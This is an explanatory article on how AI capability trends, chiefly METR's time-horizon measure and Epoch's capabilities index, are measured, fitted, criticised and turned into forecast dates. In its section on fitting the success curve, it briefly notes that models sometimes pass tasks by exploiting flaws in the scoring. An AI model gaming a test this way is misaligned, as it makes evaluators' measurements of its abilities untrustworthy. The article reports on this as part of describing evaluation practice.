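# How forecasts of AI capability are read and acted on before their effects are visible

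## What a capability trend is, and why people act on it early

A capability trend is a series of measurements of what the best AI models can do, plotted against time. Researchers often summarize a trend by its doubling time, which is how long the measured quantity takes to double. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of software task a leading model could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

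The finding soon spread beyond specialists. In April 2026 *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express described researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart. It also described hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope that the line would keep climbing. The article noted that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. People were acting on results from software tasks because of the effects they expected to follow.

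### How testers measure AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. The set of frontier models changes every few months as companies release new ones, so each point on a capability trend represents whichever model was best at the time, like the history of a world record in athletics.

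Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's result is usually the share it gets right. Some benchmarks are exams. Others give the model a job to do on a computer, such as finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. For these, testers connect the model to software that lets it run commands and read the output, and they call the combination an agent.

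Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models solve so much of the test that their scores no longer separate them. In its data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics benchmark. GSM8K therefore had little room to show progress beyond GPT-4, even though scores on OTIS Mock AIME had barely begun to rise by then.

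In spring 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that nobody could predict the benchmark scores of 2027's models, because nobody had yet written tests hard enough to challenge them. Test-writers also tend to keep the questions that current models get wrong, and Kwa and colleagues observe that this biases any comparison with humans.

### Two scales that span many years

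METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives it from each model's successes and failures on software tasks of many lengths. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them. The same scale can therefore be used to compare GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an April 2025 model that Kwa and colleagues put at 110 minutes.

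A capabilities index merges many benchmarks into a single score, much as an IQ test merges different kinds of question. The Epoch AI version, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, joins 41 benchmarks by looking at models that have taken more than one of them. GPT-4's two mathematics results are a small piece of evidence that the competition problems are much harder than the school ones, and enough overlaps of this sort put all the tests in order of difficulty. The index rests on a formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

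expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the input to σ rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 50% to 73%, but if the input rises from 4 to 5, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. This flattening is called saturation, and it makes scores near 0% or 100% a poor guide to which model is better.

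ECI scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A single score can reasonably summarize many skills because a model that ranks high on one test usually ranks high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes by hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*.

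Even long scales have a limit to what they can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's early 2026 suite take humans 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on them.

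### Exponential growth on two kinds of axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at H0 and has a doubling time T, its value after a time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

Suppose H0 is one hour and T is seven months. After seven months the value is two hours, after fourteen it is four, and after thirty-five it is thirty-two. Each doubling adds as much as the value had already reached, so the early part of the curve looks flat and the latest part looks steep, whatever date the plot ends on.

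The table shows the effect in a few estimates that METR (2026) published in January. METR corrected an error in its method in March, so its current figures differ somewhat.

| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes (height on an ordinary axis) | Doublings above GPT-4 (height on a logarithmic axis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 4.1 |
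| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 6.5 |

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. GPT-4 is near zero, and the line rises by less than an hour in almost two years, then by 260 minutes in nine months. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/T, a straight line that rises by one unit in every doubling time. On this axis, the five models climb 4.1 doublings in the first 23 months and 2.4 in the last nine. The apparent take-off is now a moderate steepening, from a doubling every 5.7 months to one every 3.7.

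Even that steepening is less certain than it looks in the table. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about one doubling either way.

A logarithmic axis can lead readers to treat equal heights as equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure comes in true units of ability. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten, for example, is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. A doubling time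 therefore always refers to a particular quantity. On METR's chart that quantity is hours of human work on software tasks, and a doubling of it doesn't establish that a model has become twice as capable.

### Capability, use and consequence

A longer time horizon is a change in capability, as measured by tests. Use is whether people give AI these longer tasks at work, and how often it then succeeds. Consequences are changes in employment, economic output, the pace of research or the risk of serious harm. The term "AI progress" is used for all three, though any one of them can change without the others.

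The tasks on METR's chart are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score them. Work inside a company is rarely like this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Succeeding about half the time on tasks of two to four hours is well short of the 27 hours that METR measured on its own tasks a few weeks later.

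In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes gaps like this as proof that the charts mislead. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference depends on whose working time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and METR's task lengths are based on people new to the project. This could explain much of Naam's gap, though not obviously all of it. Naam is still right on the practical point that a manager who reads "27 hours" as 27 hours of an experienced employee's work will be badly disappointed.

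The use of AI also depends on things no test covers, such as trust. When Claude Mythos Preview set its record in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the result would not by itself persuade American companies to give AI control. Habits can change much faster inside an AI company. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

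The effect lag is the further delay between using a technology and seeing its consequences. A firm that has automated nearly all of a job still employs someone to do the rest, so employment may hardly change while the technology improves a great deal. But a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software becomes dangerous once a single attacker has it, even if ordinary businesses have not adopted it. A slow economic response is therefore weak evidence that safety risks are also far off.

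### Why people act before they can see the consequences

Most useful responses take time to prepare. A company that wants a large data centre in two years has to arrange land, electricity and chips now. Laws also take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times during the two years a measure takes to prepare, making it 64 times as long.

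Safeguards have the same difficulty, and cryptography is a current example. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that in early December 2026 the US government and a group of technology firms including Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Organisations have to replace the older methods in every device and service that relies on them. Attackers can store encrypted messages today and read them once they have the means, so an organisation that waits for the first successful break will be too late to protect the messages already collected.

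Similar reasoning leads people to prepare for AI that speeds up its own development. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years, and Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, said that now was the time to prepare. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish early indicators of such acceleration. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier developers have also promised to choose their protections based on measured capabilities. All of them would be responding to capability or early use, because the consequences they worry about have mostly not happened yet.

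Acting early can also be a mistake. The trend may not continue, or skill at software tasks may carry over poorly to the work that matters. A data centre may then stand half empty, or a law may restrict the wrong thing. People have to choose between acting on thin evidence, which risks unnecessary spending or restrictions, and waiting for strong evidence, which risks acting too late. This is known as the evidence dilemma. A better chart makes the choice easier but doesn't remove either risk.

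By the time a test result reaches someone who has to make a decision, other people have usually added projections and interpretations to it. METR timed humans and models on a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues then projected that, if the trend held, models would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend could change and that real work might differ from their tasks. Many readers nonetheless took the paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was coming within five years, a reading that Second Thoughts set out to correct. An investor or a minister who acts on that reading is relying on data from METR's tests and on two assumptions that did not come from them: that growth will continue and that other work resembles programming.

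## How a doubling time is measured

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate based on hundreds of test runs, and the doubling time is calculated from the slope of a line through those estimates. METR's researchers are more confident in the slope than in any single point. But some errors in the points affect the slope, and these matter most for the fast growth of the last two years.

### Tasks and human times

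The method starts with tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person between one and 30 seconds. These were included so that there would be tasks easy enough for models from before 2023 to pass. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each.

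METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. The 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

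METR leaves out failed attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa explained that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When METR has no usable time for a task, as is usual for long tasks, a researcher estimates the length. In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those 31.

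### Fitting the success curve

Each model attempts each task several times, eight in the original paper and six under METR's current procedure. Staff review runs in which the model may have passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Every run then counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits this curve to the results:

p(t) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the capabilities index uses. The fit estimates two values for each model. The horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values are the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so four versions of one problem count as two tasks.

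A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that 83% of all pairings of a model with a task gave the same result on every run. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

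### From 50% to 80% and 99%

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes (161 minutes) at 50% success and 31 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers are enough to recover its whole curve. Solving the formula for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability p gives

h_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 31 = 161 × (1/4)^(1/β). Taking logarithms,

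β = ln 4 / ln(161/31) = 1.386 / 1.647 = 0.84

With this slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.84), or about 0.56. The model would succeed on about 29% of eight-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take about 12 minutes. The 99% horizon is 161 × (1/99)^(1/0.84) = 0.68 minutes, or about 40 seconds.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because its data can't support one. The 40-second figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve. If the 80% horizon were 62 minutes instead of 31 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the slope would be 1.45 and the 99% horizon would be almost seven minutes, ten times longer. An error of that size is quite possible. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tried other reasonable curves and found that they raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

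Kwa estimated in a note for METR that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The choice between 50% and 80% horizons makes little difference to the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for 50% horizons.

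### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is an ordinary straight-line fit of log2 h against release date, and the doubling time is one divided by the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating everything each time. The slope is more certain than the individual horizons because a draw with many easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which moves the line up without tilting it much.

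METR has published several doubling times since, and they differ in the models they cover as well as in the tasks.

| Source | Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | 207 days (about 7 months) | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | the original 170 | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | the revised 228 | 89 days | 17 times |
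| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | public models | new, harder tasks | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The estimated doubling time fell from seven months to 109 days mostly because the trend line was fitted from a later start date. On the original tasks, with models up to late 2025, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already seen a hint of faster growth in 2025, when o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

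The fall from 109 days to 89 came instead from METR revising its task set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, then estimated the trend again on a smaller but largely overlapping set of models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, but it accepted the change because it considered the new set better overall. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

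Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 110 days, longer than January's 89. This is poor evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks had changed again, and in January a change of tasks alone moved the estimate by 20 days. The two figures since 2024 and the November one are best read together as a doubling every three to four months.

The November figure is for tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when METR gave them work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

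### Why the newest points are the least certain

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November rate.

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need tasks on both sides of that point. A model with a one-hour horizon fails many longer tasks, so testers can estimate the point closely. The set had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail, and none longer than 30 hours. When a bootstrap draw leaves out several of the hard tasks the model failed, the curve may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation of this kind. The lower limit is firmer because the set has many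 tasks of a few hours, most of which the model passed.

Adding more long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

With so little data on the longest tasks, results on easy tasks can move the horizon in the wrong direction. In the March note for METR, Barry changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

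Small differences between leading models therefore mean very little. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes when Kwa wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

If every horizon on the chart is too long by the same factor c, then log2 h is too large by log2 c at every date, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. If the horizons were ten times too long, the line would be 3.3 doublings too high, and at the November rate a given horizon would arrive about a year later than the chart implies.

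Many of the doubtful choices in METR's method affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time. Timing top engineers instead of METR's contractors would shorten the human times, and using ordinary averages would lengthen them by about 25%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

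An error changes the slope of the trend line when it grows with task length or affects some generations of models more than others. METR found such an error in its own code in March 2026. A term in the fit that penalised steep curves had shortened the estimated horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones, by up to 20%. Both effects made growth look faster than it was, though 20% is only a third of a doubling.

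Noise in the task lengths could matter more. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because someone overestimated their length. A rough correction reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. Barry stressed that the correction is very uncertain and that the true effect could be zero.

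Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has pointed out that nobody has timed people on most of the long tasks, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Such an error affects short periods more than long ones. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks are half as long as METR believes, a trend across that whole range loses one doubling in 13, and the doubling time rises by about 8%. But between February and November 2025, the leading horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, which is only 2.4 doublings. If the last figure should have been 160 minutes, 1.4 doublings remain, and the doubling time for those nine months rises from 3.7 months to 6.4. The error would therefore erase most of the recent acceleration but only slightly change the seven-month trend since 2019.

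The chart could instead understate growth. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who work faster, and that would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

Results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, show how much the doubling time can depend on the human times. The benchmark consists of real bugs from public software projects, with estimates of how long each would take to fix. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it, against 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the estimates were for someone who already knew the code, and so understated the time for easy tasks most. That would make early horizons too short and the trend line too steep.

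### Unrealistic tasks and leaked answers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Mistakes in METR's tasks are rarely penalized, resources are rarely limited, and no task involves working with anyone else. METR's own paper lists these differences from real work. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

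Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. METR later found the same pattern across subjects. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but they also grew roughly exponentially. This suggests that unrealistic tasks mainly change the measured length of the horizon and have less effect on its doubling time.

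Even METR's messiest tasks have answers that a program can check, and AI companies can use any such task for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding each success. Kwa concedes that it is hard to build checkable tasks that don't overestimate performance in real work, because they would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. If companies increasingly train on checkable work, progress there could outpace progress elsewhere, and then even the slope of the trend would be misleading. Witkin is right that the chart can't show when AI will replace an occupation, but "almost nothing" goes too far, because a tenfold rise in a year on software tasks is evidence about software tasks at least.

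The complaint about the human sample is weaker when applied to the trend. METR's contractors may well be unrepresentative, but every model is measured against the same human times, so this would alter the doubling time only if the bias changed with task length.

Critics also worry about contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, points out that each task's topic is public, so a company could train for the tasks even by accident. It also criticizes the extent to which 14 tasks had dominated the year's discussion of AI.

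METR can check for direct leaks because about 15% of its tasks are public and the rest are private. When Barry removed the public ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that fall came from the five machine-learning research problems now in the set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry's preferred explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation, which those problems require. Even if leaked answers caused the whole fall, it would equal less than three months of growth at the November rate. But the check can't detect practice on similar tasks, the harder problem that the 2025 post raises.

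### What a different statistical model changes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen dropped that assumption in October 2026 and reanalysed METR's data with two other models. Their first replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve f, which is the same for all AI systems. Their second also gives each task i its own hidden difficulty θ_i:

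chance that system j solves task i = σ(α_j − β × θ_i)

θ_i = f(log2 T_i) + family effect + individual effect

Here α_j is the system's ability and T_i is the human time. The second model allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, as they do in practice, and tasks from one family to share a quirk. It also accounts for repeated runs, which tend to give similar results.

To compare the models, Fithian and Nguyen fitted each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been used as a test. Both new models predicted better on average than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came largely from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era. Difficulty hardly rises with task length in that range, so small differences in ability correspond to large differences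 in horizon. Some of the new estimates for these systems are outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates.

Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth, and their models do not use release dates. The new estimates should have little effect on a trend that runs from GPT-2 to the present. They could have a larger effect on a trend that starts in 2023 or 2024, because its first points are in the range where the estimates changed most.

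They also plotted the abilities α_j alone, rescaled to fit METR's axis. The result almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability at these tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate. The match depends on difficulty rising fairly steadily with log time over most of the range, which may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours.

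### Whether capability has a scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no true units, an objection that better statistics can't answer. Measuring how fast something is improving requires an interval scale, on which each unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius, but test results only rank AI models.

Growth that looks steep when measured in hours looks steady on a logarithmic scale, and another transformation could make it look like a slowdown. All of these scales rank the models in the same order, so we can't use the test results to choose between them. Whether AI capability is speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on which scale we treat as the measure of capability.

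The objection is sound against the claim that AI as a whole is "improving exponentially", but much weaker against METR's narrower claim about hours of human work, because hours are a real scale and later tests can prove the claim wrong.

A model's usefulness need not rise in proportion to its time horizon. Lewis notes that for work such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and improvements after that would matter less. Kwa points out that in everyday automation, a model with twice the horizon may need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, and each one may take a person longer to fix.

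## How a doubling time is turned into a date

Forecasters turn a doubling time into a date by counting the doublings between today's level and the level they care about, then multiplying by the time each one takes. If the time horizon is H0 now and doubles every T months, it reaches a target H* after

t = T × log2(H*/H0)

If growth is exponential, the time needed to reach a target is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A working month is 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in a little over nine months, around September 2027. At seven months per doubling, METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028.

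Even a large error in H0 or H* moves the date by only a few doubling times. If either is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by T × log2(k). A twofold error moves it by one doubling time, and a hundredfold error moves it by 6.6, which is about 24 months at the fast rate and 46 at the slow one.

Errors that large are easy to make. Horizons for visual computer use are up to 100 times shorter than those for software, so someone who applied the software figure to computer use could predict a date two years too early, even at the fast rate. The required reliability can shift the date as much. In a note for METR, Kwa wrote that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. On the fitted curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 98% horizon is about 100 times shorter than the 50% horizon, though that end of the curve is very uncertain.

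An error in the doubling time T shifts the date more when the target is further away, because the error applies to every doubling. For a one-month horizon, the fast and slow rates give dates nine months apart. For a horizon of 125 working years, which some people have used as the threshold for fully automated programming, the dates are more than three years apart, in late 2030 and mid-2034.

To use the formula, the forecaster has to choose which stretch of past data to estimate T from, whether to assume T will stay constant, and which level H* matters.

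### Which stretch of data to fit

METR's data give a doubling time of about seven months if the trend line starts in 2019 and about half that if it starts in 2024. The longer period is less sensitive to a few bad measurements, but it averages over several changes in how companies build models. The recent period reflects current methods, which is an advantage only while those methods keep producing improvements.

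*METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after METR's January 2026 update, argued that the fast rate was probably temporary. Companies had been rapidly increasing the reinforcement learning they used to train models, which was possible while it took up a small part of their computing budget. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, back towards the seven-month rate. Even then, two years of fast growth would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slow rate would.

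The same post checked whether the acceleration was specific to METR's tasks, and found that the Epoch Capabilities Index had also begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for RAND, count such comparisons among the strengths of trend extrapolation. Forecasters can judge how confident to be in a trend by whether independent trends agree with it. The index is only partly independent of METR's measure, because AI companies train for many of the skills that both test.

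There is little evidence of a slowdown so far. One reply to the post noted that 80% horizons had grown more slowly after o3, while 50% horizons had not. But METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizons are not a separate measurement. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months, from November 2026, is close to the fast rate, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

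Someone who expects the seven-month doubling time to return still has to decide where to start the projection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives eight hours in November 2026 and a working month in mid-2029. Starting instead from the 27 hours that METR measured, the same rate gives a working month in mid-2028. The later date implies that the horizon will stay flat for about a year until the old trend reaches 27 hours, which is hard to defend unless the recent measurements are badly wrong.

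Sarma and colleagues report dates for both trends rather than choosing one. Agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s on the long-run trend, or as early as late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster one.

### Exponential, superexponential and S-shaped growth

The formula also assumes that T is constant, as it is in exponential growth. In superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line on a logarithmic axis bends upwards. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling.

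Kwa accepts that there is a good argument that the time horizon will eventually grow superexponentially. An AI that could do any work a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it failed half the time. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point for such an AI to exist.

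A small change per doubling has almost no effect on near dates and a very large one on distant dates. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

3.6 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), the horizon reaches one working month after 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 if the doubling time is constant. It reaches 125 working years after 27 months, compared with 47, and becomes infinite after 36. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last (r = 1.1), the horizon reaches one working month after about 10 months and 125 working years after 90 months.

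*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four curve shapes to METR's revised data. The curves predicted held-out results about equally well, so the measurements are little help in choosing between them, but the dates they gave for a 50% horizon were far apart.

| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
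| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law, which came out superexponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

The first three shapes give dates that differ by ten months for the one-month horizon and by two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but fitting it to the data hardly changed the date assumed at the start. METR staff replied that results going back to GPT-2 should favour an exponential or a slightly faster power law. When the author added those results, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

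A more dramatic claim of superexponential growth comes from changing what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the reliability of models with that of METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than a person. This horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. That trend suggested models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But many of the testers' failures had little to do with the task, so the measure understates how reliable people are and shows models overtaking them too soon.

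### Why METR uses an exponential

METR uses an exponential mainly because it fits the data well. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons explained 98% of their variation, and Kwa and colleagues found that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted substantially worse. They also tried a sigmoid, which put the slowdown far in the future.

*How to game the METR plot* objected that the exponential comes almost automatically from the logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that fitting a different curve to each model also gave an exponential. The researcher attributed this to the lengths of METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' overall scores have risen by a roughly constant amount each year. Each steady gain in score therefore multiplies the horizon in hours. According to another reply,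 the average score rose from 66% to 75% between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the horizon roughly tripled. The exponential is thus a pattern observed in the results, and there is no theory for predicting how long it should last.

### Whether the curve is about to flatten

The usual objection to an exponential trend is that it will turn out to be the start of an S-curve. Early data can't settle this, because an S-curve lies below the exponential it began as by exactly the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% lower. At half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, it is 50% lower, or one doubling. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the trend could be passing its inflection point without any single model's result showing it.

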